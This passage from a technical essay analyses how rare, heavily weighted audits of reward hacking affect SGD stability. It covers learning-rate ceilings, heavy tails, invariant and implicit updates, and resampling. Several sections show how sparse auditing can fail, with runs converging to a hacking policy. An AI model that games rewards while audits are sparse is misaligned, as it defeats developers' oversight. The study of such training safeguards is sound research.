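where the bars denote averages over episodes. Suppose one episode in ten has curvature 10 and the rest have none. Auditing all of them at 0.01 gives a ceiling of 0.002. Spending the same audit budget on the one in ten, at a probability of 0.1, raises the ceiling to 0.02. An and Ying (2021), in *Combining resampling and reweighting for faithful stochastic optimization*, propose a rule of this kind, which samples each term in proportion to the length of its gradient and weights it by the inverse, so that every weighted gradient has the same length. Part of that length is available before an audit in policy-gradient training, because the vector $s$ depends only on the response. The corrected advantage isn't.

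### Larger batches

Averaging over a batch of $B$ episodes makes the number of audits in each step less erratic. If $K$ is that number, a step multiplies the distance by $1 - \eta h K/(Bp)$, and the variance of $K$ is $Bp(1-p)$. The mean-square factor becomes

$$1 - 2\eta h + \eta^2h^2\left(1 + \frac{1-p}{Bp}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \eta < \frac{2}{h}\cdot\frac{Bp}{1 + (B-1)p}.$$

With $B = 64$, $p = 0.01$ and $h = 1$, the ceiling is $1.28/1.63$, or about 0.79. This is nearly forty times the ceiling for single episodes. The best learning rate is always half the ceiling.

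| Batch size | Ceiling on the learning rate | Mean squared distance left after 1,024 episodes at the best rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.003% |
| 16 | 0.28 | 0.007% |
| 64 | 0.79 | 0.03% |
| 256 | 1.44 | 0.6% |
| 1,024 | 1.82 | 9% |

The last column shows the opposite trend because training with larger batches takes fewer steps. Batching lets a developer keep a normal learning rate for the other gradients, but it doesn't get more out of each audit.

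Mulayoff and Michaeli help explain the batch formula by showing that, for a large dataset, SGD with batch size $B$ has the same mean-square limit as a procedure that takes a single-example step with probability of about $1/B$ and a full-batch step otherwise. They conclude that even moderate batches make SGD about as stable as full-batch gradient descent, but this applies when examples have similar curvatures. With rare weights, the curvatures differ greatly, since one episode in 100 has curvature 100 and the others have zero. For this case, their bound on the required batch size gives 891 episodes to bring the ceiling within 10% of the full-batch value.

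These ceilings matter in practice only if real runs come close to them. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, measured how close they come in the pretraining of a language model with 150 million parameters. They replaced the loss around saved checkpoints with a quadratic approximation, continued training with the learning rate and the batch size each multiplied by factors from ¼ to 4, and counted how many of ten runs diverged. Most of training took place within a factor of two of the point where runs diverge. At batch sizes of 1 and 64, that point depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, as the formula above predicts when $Bp$ is small. At 1,024, it depended on the learning rate alone.

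A run tuned that tightly cannot tolerate weights of 100. Their experiments did not involve reinforcement learning, so the comparison is only suggestive, but one result resembles the audit problem. When they froze the Adam optimizer's divisors, a few sequences had such extreme curvature that a single spike made nearly every setting diverge. They had to remove the most extreme 1% of sequences to get a usable measurement.

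### When unaudited steps also reduce the error

So far nothing has happened between audits. In real training other gradients are at work there, and some of them may pull in the right direction. Suppose a second gradient, also with curvature 1 and pulling towards the same point, arrives on every step whether or not an audit happens. With $p = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.05$, a step multiplies the distance by

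$$1 - 0.05 = 0.95 \ \text{ without an audit}, \qquad 1 - 0.05\,(1 + 100) = -4.05 \ \text{ with one}.$$

The mean-square factor is $0.99 \times 0.95^2 + 0.01 \times 4.05^2 = 1.0575$, so the mean squared distance grows by 5.75% a step.

A single run behaves differently. Its distance after $k$ steps is a product of $k$ factors, so the logarithm of the distance is a sum, and by the law of large numbers that sum follows the average logarithm:

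$$0.99\,\ln 0.95 + 0.01\,\ln 4.05 = -0.0508 + 0.0140 = -0.0368 .$$

This average logarithm, called the *Lyapunov exponent*, is negative, so a typical run shrinks its distance by about 3.6% a step and settles. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that in one dimension, with no other noise, the parameter converges in probability exactly when the Lyapunov exponent is negative. Mean-square stability implies convergence in probability, but not the reverse.

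A run of 200 steps that starts at a distance of 1 has two audits on average, and two audits leave it at a distance of about 0.0006. It ends farther away than it started only if it has at least eight audits, which happens in about one run in a thousand. The mean squared distance nevertheless grows to about 72,000. Runs with around 31 audits account for most of this figure, and the probability of so many is roughly $10^{-26}$. A simulation of a million runs would usually give a mean square in single digits, because it would contain none of the runs that account for most of the true value.

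Meterez and colleagues give a starker example, in which each step multiplies the parameter by 0 or $-2$ with equal probability. Every run eventually hits zero and stays there, but the mean square doubles at each step. They also found hints of this gap in their language model, where some stable settings became unstable when the learning rate and batch size were both halved. Halving both lowers the learning rate and leaves their ratio unchanged, so it could not cause instability if the mean square determined stability.

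The two ceilings differ only because the steps between audits help. In the first model, where unaudited steps do nothing, the average logarithm is $p\ln|1 - \eta h/p|$, which turns positive at exactly $\eta = 2p/h$, so the two ceilings coincide. With the second gradient, the mean-square ceiling is $4/103$, or about 0.039, while a typical run settles at any learning rate up to about 1.95. For networks that are not linear or quadratic, *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) presents a theorem that the sign of the Lyapunov exponent determines whether SGD is locally stable at a well-behaved global minimum. It also warns that the exponent is hard to use farther from the minimum.

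### An average that leaves the hack while most runs approach it

In that example the typical run did better than the average over runs. With one sign changed it does worse.

Let $\theta = 0$ now stand for a policy that always hacks. The proxy pulls towards it with curvature 1 on every episode, and full auditing would add a push away from it with curvature 2, so on average the gradient pushes the policy away from hacking. With the same audit probability and learning rate as before, an unaudited step multiplies the distance from the hack by 0.95, and an audited one multiplies it by $1 - 0.05\,(1 - 200) = 10.95$. The average distance grows by 5% a step, as it would under full auditing. But the average logarithm of the multiplier is $-0.0508 + 0.0239 = -0.027$, so nearly every run converges to the hack. After 200 steps, the average distance is about 17,000 times its starting value, while a run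 with the expected two audits is at about half a percent of its starting distance.

Ziyin and colleagues study this effect at saddle points where the gradient noise vanishes. They find that SGD can converge to such a point even though the average gradient points away from it, if the nearby noise is strong enough relative to the average gradient. A smaller learning rate prevents this. In the audit example, the typical run also moves away from the hack once $\eta$ is below about 0.013.

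I would not treat this example as a prediction about language models, because it needs gradients that shrink in proportion to the distance from the hack. Policy gradients do shrink as one response becomes near-certain, but not necessarily at that rate. Noise that doesn't shrink would also keep pushing the parameter away from the hack. Still, the average is exactly right, as in the two-armed example of Chung and colleagues, yet almost every run ends in the wrong place here, compared with a minority of runs in theirs.

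### Where the power law comes from

Return to the model in which both gradients pull towards the right point, and add some ordinary noise $b_k$ at each step, for instance from variation between tasks:

$$\theta_{k+1} = a_k\theta_k + b_k, \qquad a_k = 0.95 \text{ or } {-4.05}.$$

The parameter now keeps fluctuating. Its distribution converges because the average logarithm of $|a_k|$ is negative, and the limiting distribution has a power-law tail even if the noise is bounded. Harry Kesten proved the central theorem about such recursions in 1973.

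The idea behind it fits in a few lines. Suppose the tail is $\Pr(|\theta| > t) \approx c\,t^{-\alpha}$. Far from the centre the added noise is negligible, so after one more step

$$\Pr(|a\theta| > t) \approx \mathbb{E}\!\left[c\left(\frac{t}{|a|}\right)^{-\alpha}\right] = c\,t^{-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}|a|^{\alpha} .$$

The shape can stay the same only if $\mathbb{E}|a|^\alpha = 1$. Here that means

$$0.99 \times 0.95^{\alpha} + 0.01 \times 4.05^{\alpha} = 1,$$

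and the positive solution is $\alpha \approx 1.53$. Since this is below 2, the parameter has infinite variance.

Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, quote a one-dimensional version of the theorem. It requires that a stationary distribution exists, that some positive $\alpha$ solves the equation, that the noise has a finite moment of order $\alpha$, and that the possible values of $\ln|a|$ are not all whole multiples of one number. This model meets all four conditions. It meets the last because such a common unit would require $81^m \times 19^n = 20^{m+n}$ for some positive whole numbers $m$ and $n$, which is impossible because the left side is odd and the right side is even.

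The power law arises from audits that come close together. One audit roughly quadruples the distance, and undoing that takes about 27 unaudited steps. There is about a 24% chance that another audit arrives sooner, in which case the distance quadruples again. Each further audit in such a cluster multiplies the distance by about four and the cluster's probability by a fraction. The distance therefore grows exponentially with the number of audits while the probability falls exponentially, which produces a power law.

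| Learning rate | Factor without an audit | Factor with an audit | Mean square per step, without noise | Typical distance per step, without noise | Tail index with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.01 | −3.0% | −5.4% | no power law |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | −2.03 | −2.7% | −2.3% | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | −4.05 | +5.75% | −3.6% | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −9.1 | +63% | −7.9% | 1.1 |
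| 0.5 | 0.5 | −49.5 | nearly 25-fold growth | −48% | 1.0 |

The tail index crosses 2 exactly at the mean-square ceiling of 0.039. Below $\eta = 2/101$, or about 0.0198, only the noise can increase the distance, and the power law disappears.

No weight exceeds 100, so the IPW gradient at a fixed parameter has finite moments. The infinite variance comes from repeatedly multiplying the parameter.

### SGD produces heavy tails without audits

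Heavy tails can arise in the same way without audits or large weights. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, point out that SGD on a least-squares problem is a recursion of this form, because each batch has its own curvature and so multiplies the parameters by a different random factor. Their simplest example fits a line to normally distributed data, one point at a time, with a learning rate of ½. A data point $x$ multiplies the parameter by $1 - x^2/2$, which increases the distance whenever $|x| > 2$, or about once in 22 steps. The theorem predicts a tail index of 2.90, and a fit to ten million simulated steps gave $2.95 \pm 0.06$. Even with that much data from a known power law, a statistical test couldn't rule out a lognormal distribution, so heavy tails may be hard to diagnose from one training run.

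They distinguish this mechanism from one in which the parameters inherit heavy tails from gradient noise that already follows a power law. A smaller learning rate makes tails from repeated multiplication lighter and can remove them, as in the table, but it doesn't change the index of tails inherited from the gradient noise.

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues worked out the dependence on the settings exactly for linear regression with normally distributed inputs of variance $\sigma^2$ in $d$ dimensions. With batch size $b$, the parameters have infinite variance once the learning rate exceeds

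$$\eta_{\text{crit}} = \frac{2b}{\sigma^2\,(d + b + 1)},$$

although SGD still settles into a stationary distribution for some range above this. As long as the index is at least 1, a higher learning rate, a smaller batch or a higher curvature makes the tail heavier. More dimensions do so as well. For $d = 100$, $\sigma = 1$ and single examples, the threshold is about 0.0196, almost the same as the 0.02 that an audit probability of 0.01 gives in one dimension. So rare weights aggravate a problem that high-dimensional training may have anyway.

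According to both papers, heavy tails help SGD jump out of poor minima and may lead to models that perform better on new data. I doubt this benefit carries over to audits. A large jump after a caught hack could move the model away from a hacking policy, but it could just as easily destroy a correct one.

Averaging saved checkpoints can reduce the noise, but it is less effective when the tails are heavy. For a tail index $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues show that the error of an average over $K$ steps of their regression problem shrinks as $K^{-(1 - 1/\alpha)}$ instead of $K^{-1/2}$. At an index of 1.53, reducing the error tenfold would take about 800 times as many steps, rather than 100 times as many.

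### Guarantees for a single run

A developer who trains one model wants a bound that holds for most runs, not for their average. Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, prove such bounds for noise whose tails can be as heavy as a lognormal distribution's but whose moments are all finite. With probability $1 - \delta$, their bound on the squared gradients during $T$ steps holds with a factor of

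$$\exp\!\left(2\,[\ln(T/\delta)]^{1/\beta}\right),$$

where a smaller $\beta$ allows heavier tails. For 20,000 steps and 95% confidence the factor is about 1,300 at $\beta = 2$, and it approaches 7 for very light tails. They note that gradients from a finite dataset are always bounded at a fixed parameter, and that the scale of the noise still matters, as it does with IPW.

Without clipping, the theorem of Tong and colleagues requires a learning rate of at most $1/(2b)$, where $b$ is an upper bound on the curvature of every example. In the model with both gradients, an audited episode has curvature 101, so the learning rate can be at most 0.005, about an eighth of the mean-square ceiling. It also requires a single noise scale along the whole path, but in this model the noise grows with the distance. The theorem therefore excludes the settings that produce power laws. Gradient clipping removes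 the limit on the learning rate but biases the gradient. According to *Convergence Analysis of Randomized Subspace Normalized SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026), analyses of clipping often rely on carefully tuned thresholds and on properties of the noise that a developer would have to know in advance.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Tail Laws for Nonlinear SGD with Infinite-Variance Gradients*, take on the harder case in which the gradient noise itself has infinite variance, with a tail index $t$ between 1 and 2. An audit rule without a minimum probability can produce this: the index is 1.5, for example, if audit probabilities have density $1/(2\sqrt p)$ between 0 and 1. The expected loss can then be infinite after a single step, even though most runs stay close to the optimum. Li and colleagues therefore calculate how often the final parameter misses by more than a given distance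 $u$. In one dimension with curvature $h$, for small learning rates and distances that are large compared with the usual fluctuations,

$$\Pr(\text{error} > u) \approx \frac{\Pr(\text{noise} > u/\eta)}{t\,h\,\eta}.$$

A large error here almost always comes from one huge gradient, which has to exceed $u/\eta$ to move the parameter by $u$. The division by $t h\eta$ accounts for the number of recent steps in which such a gradient could have arrived and still have an effect. In the recursion with bounded weights, a large error takes a cluster of audits instead.

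Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch reduces the chance of a large error only slowly. For a pure power law, that chance is proportional to $(\eta/B)^{t-1}$, so at an index of $t = 1.5$, a batch four times as large halves it, and a batch sixteen times as large cuts it to a quarter.

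## Updates that allow for the size of the weight: Karampatziakis and Langford's online learner

Lowering the learning rate protects a run from large weights, but it slows everything else the model learns. An alternative is to keep the learning rate and change how the weight enters the step. Karampatziakis and Langford (2010), in *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*, start from the principle that an example with weight 100 should have the same effect as 100 ordinary copies of it. Multiplying its gradient by 100 does not achieve this, because a gradient describes the loss only near the current parameters. The gradient usually shrinks as the model fits the example better, so the hundredth copy should move the parameters much less than the first. Multiplication gives every copy the gradient of the first, which can carry the model far past the point where it fits the example.

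They reject two simple ways to avoid this problem. A developer could pass over the data many times and include each example in a number of passes equal to its weight, but this is slow. Keeping each example with a probability proportional to its weight is fast but wastes data. With weights of 1 and 100, it would discard 99% of the unaudited episodes.

### The limit of many small steps

Their learner is a linear model that trains on one example at a time. For an example with features $x$ and target $y$, it predicts $w^\top x$. Let $r = w^\top x - y$ be the *residual*, the prediction minus the target, and let the loss be $r^2/2$. The gradient is then $r\,x$, and an ordinary step at learning rate $\eta$ changes the residual to

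$$r_{\text{new}} = (w - \eta r x)^\top x - y = \left(1 - \eta\|x\|^2\right) r .$$

Training on $k$ copies in a row therefore multiplies the residual by $(1 - \eta\|x\|^2)^k$, while one step with the gradient scaled by $k$ multiplies it by $1 - k\eta\|x\|^2$. The two factors are nearly equal when $k\eta\|x\|^2$ is small.

The formula for repeated copies requires a whole-number weight, and other losses do not give such a simple formula. Karampatziakis and Langford therefore split each copy into $n$ copies, divide the learning rate by $n$, and let $n$ grow:

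$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\left(1 - \frac{\eta\|x\|^2}{n}\right)^{nk} = e^{-k\eta\|x\|^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_{\text{new}} = w - \frac{r}{\|x\|^2}\left(1 - e^{-k\eta\|x\|^2}\right)x .$$

This *importance-invariant* update takes about as much computation as an ordinary step and also works for fractional weights. For other losses, Karampatziakis and Langford solve a differential equation that follows the gradient continuously for a time $k$. For the hinge loss, which falls in a straight line to zero and stays there, the resulting update multiplies the gradient by the weight but stops where the loss reaches zero.

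The *implicit update*, an older, related method, uses the gradient at the end of the step instead of at the beginning. For squared loss, the new residual satisfies $r_{\text{new}} = r - k\eta\|x\|^2\,r_{\text{new}}$, which gives $r_{\text{new}} = r/(1 + k\eta\|x\|^2)$. For most other losses, it needs an iterative solver.

With a learning rate of 0.05 and features of length 1, the three updates turn a residual of 1 into:

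| Weight | Multiplied gradient | Invariant update | Implicit update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| 100 | −4 | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | −49 | practically 0 | 0.02 |

At a weight of 100, multiplication makes the loss on this example 16 times as large as before.

The invariant update is called invariant because one update with weight 100 has the same effect as two in a row with weight 50. This isn't true of multiplying the gradient by the weight, where one step with weight 100 turns a residual of 1 into −4 and two steps with weight 50 turn it into 2.25. It isn't true of the implicit update either, which leaves 0.17 after the single step and 0.08 after the two. But the invariant and implicit updates are both *safe*, meaning that the residual never changes sign, however large the weight or the learning rate.

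### Fewer labels and less tuning

Karampatziakis and Langford tested the updates on active learning, where large weights arise naturally, making one pass through each of four text-classification datasets. For each example, the program estimated how much weight the opposite label would need to change the current classification. The smaller this weight, the more likely the program was to request the true label, and each requested label got the usual inverse-probability weight. Because the probability of requesting a label fell in proportion to the learning rate, the weights grew at least as fast as the square root of the number of examples seen.

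They measured success by dividing the number of labels ordinary training needs to reach a given accuracy by the number active learning needs. With multiplied gradients, the ratios on the four datasets were 0.45, 0.54, 1.28 and 1.59. On the first two, active learning needed roughly twice as many labels as ordinary training, which labels every example in order. With the invariant and implicit updates, the ratios ranged from 1.82 to 7.56.

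This large effect came from changing only the treatment of weights, but it probably has two causes. The program used the update rule both to learn from labels and to decide which ones to request, so some of the saving may come from better choices of labels. The comparison also takes the best of nearly 2,000 settings per method, judged by error on the test set, and a developer with one expensive run can't choose settings that way.

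A second experiment tested how much tuning each method needs, but with every weight equal to 1. For squared loss, 30.6% of 198 learning-rate schedules came within 0.001 of the best accuracy with the invariant update, compared with 3.1% with ordinary steps. For logistic loss, which has no point to overshoot, the shares were 10.9% and 5.0%. After a full search, the two methods' best accuracies were close, and on one dataset ordinary steps did slightly better for all four losses.

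The learning rate schedules favoured the safe updates, because initial rates ranged from roughly the value that removes an example's whole error in one step to 1,024 times that value. The result is still relevant to large weights, since the weight and the learning rate enter the update only through their product. But a uniformly high learning rate doesn't change the balance between examples, as a rare large weight is meant to do.

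### A better bound on regret

*Regret* is the total loss a learner incurs during training minus the total loss of some fixed predictor on the same examples. Karampatziakis and Langford showed only that the regret of their update grows at the same rate as that of ordinary gradient descent when the weights are 1, the loss is squared loss and the features have length 1. Chen and Orabona (2023) later proved, in *Implicit Interpretation of Importance Weight Aware Updates*, that the update has a better upper bound on regret than plain gradient steps.

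In the standard bound, each step adds $\eta/2$ times the squared length of the weighted gradient. The invariant update subtracts a nonnegative amount from this. For the example in the table, with a residual of 1 and a weight of 100, the weighted gradient has length 100, so an ordinary step adds $0.025 \times 100^2 = 250$ to the bound. Chen and Orabona's formula gives about 42 for the invariant update. With a weight of 1, an ordinary step adds 0.025 and the invariant update adds 0.024, so nearly all the improvement comes from the heavily weighted examples.

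The proof covers linear predictors and convex losses whose first and third derivatives have the same sign along the path of the update. Squared, logistic and exponential losses meet this condition. Plain gradient steps could still do better on a particular sequence of examples, since the proof only shows a lower upper bound, but experiments also favor the invariant update. On regression tasks, Chen and Orabona varied the initial learning rate from 0.001 to 1,000 and found plain steps very sensitive to it, while the invariant and implicit updates worked over a much broader range. They also report that the invariant update is part of the default optimizer in Vowpal Wabbit, a library for large-scale machine learning.

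### Why a bounded step is biased

The invariant update protects the learner because an audit can move the prediction to its target but no further. This limit also means that the average step no longer equals the one that full auditing would give. With a weight of 100 and a learning rate of 0.05, the unbiased step would cover five times the distance to the target, while the invariant step covers 99.3% of it. An unbiased step with a weight of about 20 would cover the same distance, and raising the weight to 1,000 would barely change the invariant step.

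This matters when audits have to outweigh another signal. Suppose a parameter has squared loss and unit curvature, and that each unaudited episode pulls it towards 1 with weight 1. One episode in 100 gets an audit and pulls it towards 0 with weight 100. The two pulls balance at $99/199$, or about 0.50. In the long run, the parameter behaves as follows:

| Learning rate | Average, multiplied | Standard deviation, multiplied | Average, invariant | Standard deviation, invariant |
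| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | infinite | 0.83 | 0.26 |

Multiplying by the weight keeps the average correct at every learning rate in the table, but a rate of 0.05 exceeds the mean-square ceiling from the previous section. The invariant update always stays between 0 and 1, but at 0.05 it settles much closer to the proxy's target. Its bias is negligible only at 0.001, where multiplying works equally well.

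Some bias can be worth accepting. At a learning rate of 0.01, the invariant update has a mean squared error of 0.065 around the balance point, compared with 0.084 for multiplication. At a rate of 0.05, a developer who can't lower the learning rate would presumably prefer a consistent answer of about 0.83 to one with infinite variance. But neither answer is acceptable if the parameter determines whether a model hacks.

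The bias arises because the invariant update has the same effect as applying 100 copies of the episode in a row. After the first 60 or so, only about 5% of the original error is left, so the remaining copies barely change the parameter. If the same copies were spread across training, the proxy would pull the parameter back towards 1 between them, and each copy would move it away again.

### Policy gradients have no target to stop at

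Squared loss has a target at which the learner should stop. A caught hack in policy-gradient training has no target, only a negative number, such as the −200 in the running example. In that example, each episode's push is constant, so its loss is a straight line. A hundred small steps along a straight line cover the same distance as one step a hundred times as long, so the invariant update is the same as the ordinary one.

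Real policy gradients change as the parameters move, but not always in the helpful direction. Suppose a single parameter is the log-odds of hacking, the hack rate is 50%, and an audited hack has a corrected reward of −200. At a learning rate of 0.05, one multiplied step lowers the log-odds by $0.05 \times 200 \times 0.5 = 5$, which cuts the hack rate to 0.7%.

The result of following the gradient continuously depends on which function the training code differentiates. One common choice is the reward times the log-probability of the response. Its gradient doubles as the hack becomes rare, so the log-odds fall by 9 and the hack rate ends at about 0.01%. With this function, taking small steps makes the correction larger. Another choice is the reward times the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. Its gradient is the same at the start but shrinks as the hack becomes rare, and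 the hack rate ends at 6.4%.

The implicit update can fail worse if the code approximates it carelessly. *Fast Compute for ML Optimization* (2026) describes the usual shortcut, a single iteration of Newton's method for each data point. In one dimension, this divides the ordinary step by $1 + \eta H$, where $H$ is the curvature of the loss, which shrinks the step when the curvature is positive. In the log-probability version above, $H$ is −50 and the divisor is $1 - 2.5 = -1.5$, so the step changes sign and the hack rate rises from 50% to 97%.

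### Recent updates for value estimates and deep networks

The closest recent relative that handles importance weights explicitly is an implicit form of *temporal-difference learning*, a method for estimating the future reward from each state. Kim, Toulis and Laber (2025), in *Stabilizing Temporal Difference Learning via Implicit Stochastic Recursion*, include a version for data from a different policy, where each observation carries a weight $\rho$, the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action taken. With features $\phi$ and step size $\alpha$, the factor in front of the prediction error becomes

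$$\frac{\alpha\rho}{1 + \alpha\rho\|\phi\|^2},$$

which can never exceed $1/\|\phi\|^2$. This is the implicit update from the table with $\rho$ as the weight. The method also has a second correction term, and in directions perpendicular to $\phi$ that term still grows in proportion to $\rho$, so the full step is not bounded.

Kim and colleagues prove a bound on the error after a finite number of steps. The bound holds for any initial step size, provided that the algorithm also keeps the parameters within a fixed radius. Their step sizes shrink over time, so $\alpha\rho$ tends to zero for any fixed $\rho$, and the bias from a bounded step shrinks too. The row for a learning rate of 0.001 above shows the same effect.

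These closed forms exist because the model is linear, so every gradient for a given example points along $x$ and only the length of the update has to be computed. In a deep network, the gradient's direction changes as the parameters move, so the nearest equivalent is to take several small steps on the same episode, recomputing the gradient before each one. The number of steps need not equal the weight. In the squared-loss example, five steps with weight 20 each are enough to avoid overshooting. At an audit probability of 0.01, even 100 steps per audited episode would only about double the number of gradient computations and would require no extra responses.

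In *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) take a single step instead of repeated ones. They set its length by dividing the intended change in the network's output by how fast the output changes along the step. For a policy, the intended change in an action's log-probability is proportional to the action's advantage divided by the average size of recent advantages. In tests on three simulated robots, 98% of the actual policy changes were between 0.94 and 1.033 times the intended ones, so one step can control a deep network's output well, at least for changes of the size they used.

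They point out that their rule does not limit the effect of a rare large advantage. In the running example, the average size of a push is about 3, so a caught hack would still change its log-probability by 67 times the usual setting. They also warn that choosing the step length from the sampled action can alter the expected direction of the update. The basic rule divides each push by the squared length of its gradient. In a model with two possible responses and a hack rate of 5%, the length before squaring is 0.95 for a hack and 0.05 for a correct response, so the rule raises the influence of correct responses relative to hacks by a factor of 361. The change in direction did not hinder learning in their experiments, but those had no audit weights whose balance it could upset.

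A large step on one example can also change a network's output for others, because the network uses the same parameters for all of them. Sharifnassab and colleagues tried a safeguard against this, but it did not help on their benchmarks. A two-prompt example in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) shows that smaller steps do not solve the problem. Even following the gradient of the average reward continuously drives success on one prompt to 100% and on the other to zero.

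Exact *proximal* updates succeed on both prompts. Each update maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy's behaviour has moved, and in this example it adds $1/\beta$ to the log-odds of success on each prompt. But the shift is proportional to the reward, so a corrected reward of −200 would still move the log-odds 200 times as far as a reward of −1.

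## Repeating audited episodes instead of multiplying their gradients

A large weight on an episode represents many copies of it. Karampatziakis and Langford's updates apply all the copies at once, but a developer can also spread them over time by training on the episode often, with an ordinary weight each time. This is called *resampling*, whereas *reweighting* multiplies the gradient. An and colleagues compared the two on data that heavily underrepresents one group relative to the population.

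Suppose group $i$ makes up a share $a_i$ of the population but a share $f_i$ of the data, and its examples have gradient $g_i$. Reweighting draws the group with probability $f_i$ and multiplies its gradient by $a_i/f_i$. Resampling draws it with probability $a_i$ and leaves the gradient alone. Either way, the group contributes $a_i g_i$ to the expected gradient, but its contributions to the second moment differ:

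$$\text{reweighting: } f_i\left(\frac{a_i}{f_i}\,g_i\right)^2 = \frac{a_i}{f_i}\cdot a_i g_i^2, \qquad \text{resampling: } a_i g_i^2 .$$

The group's part of the second moment is larger under reweighting than under repetition, by a factor of exactly the group's weight. With a weight of 100, it is 100 times as large.

### A run that leaves the better minimum

In the main example of An and colleagues, the first group is 40% of the population but 90% of the data, and the second is 60% of the population but 10% of the data. The weights are therefore 0.44 and 6. The first group's loss is a bowl with its lowest point at $\theta = -1$ and is flat for positive $\theta$. The second group's loss is an equally deep bowl around $\theta = 1$ and is flat for negative $\theta$. Since the second group is larger in the population, $\theta = 1$ is the better minimum.

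At a learning rate of 0.5, a reweighted draw from the second group multiplies the parameter's signed distance from 1 by $1 - 0.5 \times 6 = -2$. A run that starts at 1.1 moves to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and then −2.2 in five such draws, which take about 50 steps. The second group's loss is flat when the parameter is negative, so only the first group moves it there. Those small steps lead to −1 without overshooting, and the run never returns to the positive side.

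With resampling, a draw from the second group multiplies the distance from 1 by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the run settles at the better minimum. The mean-square condition from the one-parameter model gives these ceilings on the learning rate:

| | Reweighting | Resampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better minimum, $\theta = 1$ | 0.33 | 2 |
| Worse minimum, $\theta = -1$ | 4.5 | 2 |

Reweighting makes the better minimum six times harder to stay in and the worse one easier to stay in. In simulations by An and colleagues, the difference between the methods disappeared at learning rates below about 0.4, close to the threshold calculated here.

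### Unequal noise at a small learning rate

A lower learning rate does not always remove the problem. An and colleagues constructed a second example with V-shaped losses, whose gradients stay the same size however close the parameter is to the minimum. Each loss also has a slight slope towards its own minimum on the other group's side. They approximated training by a continuous random process, for which the long-run density at a minimum is proportional to

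$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\exp\!\left(\frac{2D}{\eta\,\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is the depth of the minimum and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise around it. If the noise is the same everywhere, the deeper minimum has the higher density. With unequal noise, what counts at a small learning rate is $D/\sigma^2$. Ignoring the slight slopes, the values for the same population and data shares are:

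| | Depth | Noise variance, reweighting | $D/\sigma^2$, reweighting | Noise variance, resampling | $D/\sigma^2$, resampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better minimum | 0.6 | 3.24 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 2.5 |
| Worse minimum | 0.4 | 0.018 | 22.5 | 0.24 | 1.7 |

Under reweighting, the noise variance is about 180 times higher at the better minimum, and a run ends up at the worse one. In a simulation at a learning rate of 0.12, a reweighted run that started at 0.9 moved to −1, while a resampled run stayed near 1.

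The continuous approximation is crude for rare large steps, but the individual steps have the same asymmetry. At this learning rate, each reweighted draw from the second group moves the parameter by 0.72 near the better minimum and can leave it as low as 0.28. From there, the slight slope carries it below zero if the next 53 draws all come from the first group, which happens with a probability of about 0.4%. Returning is practically impossible, since it would take a long cluster of rare draws.

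At a tenth of the learning rate, crossing over would take more than 1,700 draws in a row from the first group. The long-run density would still favour the worse minimum, but no real run would last long enough to get there. This fits An and colleagues' finding that the two methods behave alike at learning rates below about 0.12.

Resampling does not always help, because gradients can differ in size even without weights. In a follow-up, An and Ying made the second group's slope five times as steep and drew both groups in their correct proportions. Ordinary SGD then left the better minimum too. SGD stayed there when they drew the steep group in 88% of steps instead of 60% and multiplied its gradient by 0.68, which makes the steps of both groups equally long.

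### Experiments on fixed datasets

An and colleagues ran two experiments with Adam. In the first, they trained a small network to predict which bank customers would take out a deposit. The data contained 4,640 acceptances and 36,548 refusals, but they treated the two outcomes as equally important. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that the network scores a random customer who accepted above a random customer who refused. The average ROC-AUC over ten runs of five *epochs* (passes through the data) was 0.9277 without correction, 0.9312 with reweighting and 0.9516 with resampling.

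Some of this advantage may come from extra training. If the copies brought the smaller group up to the size of the larger one, each epoch had about 77% more examples and therefore more steps. In the second experiment, on Californian house prices, resampling lowered the mean squared error by 23%, and reweighting lowered it by 10% to 13%, depending on the weights. Resampled runs also differed less from one another. Extra steps are less likely to explain the gap in this experiment, because training ran for 400 epochs.

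The third experiment estimated the long-term value of each position on a ring of 32 states. The policy being evaluated moves left or right with equal probability, but the data came from a policy that prefers one direction. The reweighted estimates got worse as that preference grew, while the resampled ones hardly changed. *Importance Resampling for Off-policy Prediction* (Schlegel, Chung and colleagues, 2019) applies resampling to a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. The method draws from the buffer in proportion to the importance weights and then applies ordinary updates. In several small environments, its updates were less variable and it needed less data than multiplying by the weights.

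These comparisons leave open whether resampling leads to a better model or only reaches the same one sooner. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Upsample or Upweight?* on translation models trained on a common and a rare language pair. They used 40 million English–French sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones, and their strongest setting raised the Romanian share from 1.5% to about 30%, equivalent to a weight of about 20. In a similar comparison with Czech, the variance of the gradient's length between batches was 2.25 with weights and 0.62 with resampling. Resampling always converged faster, but both methods reached the same validation loss given enough steps.

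### Replaying audited episodes

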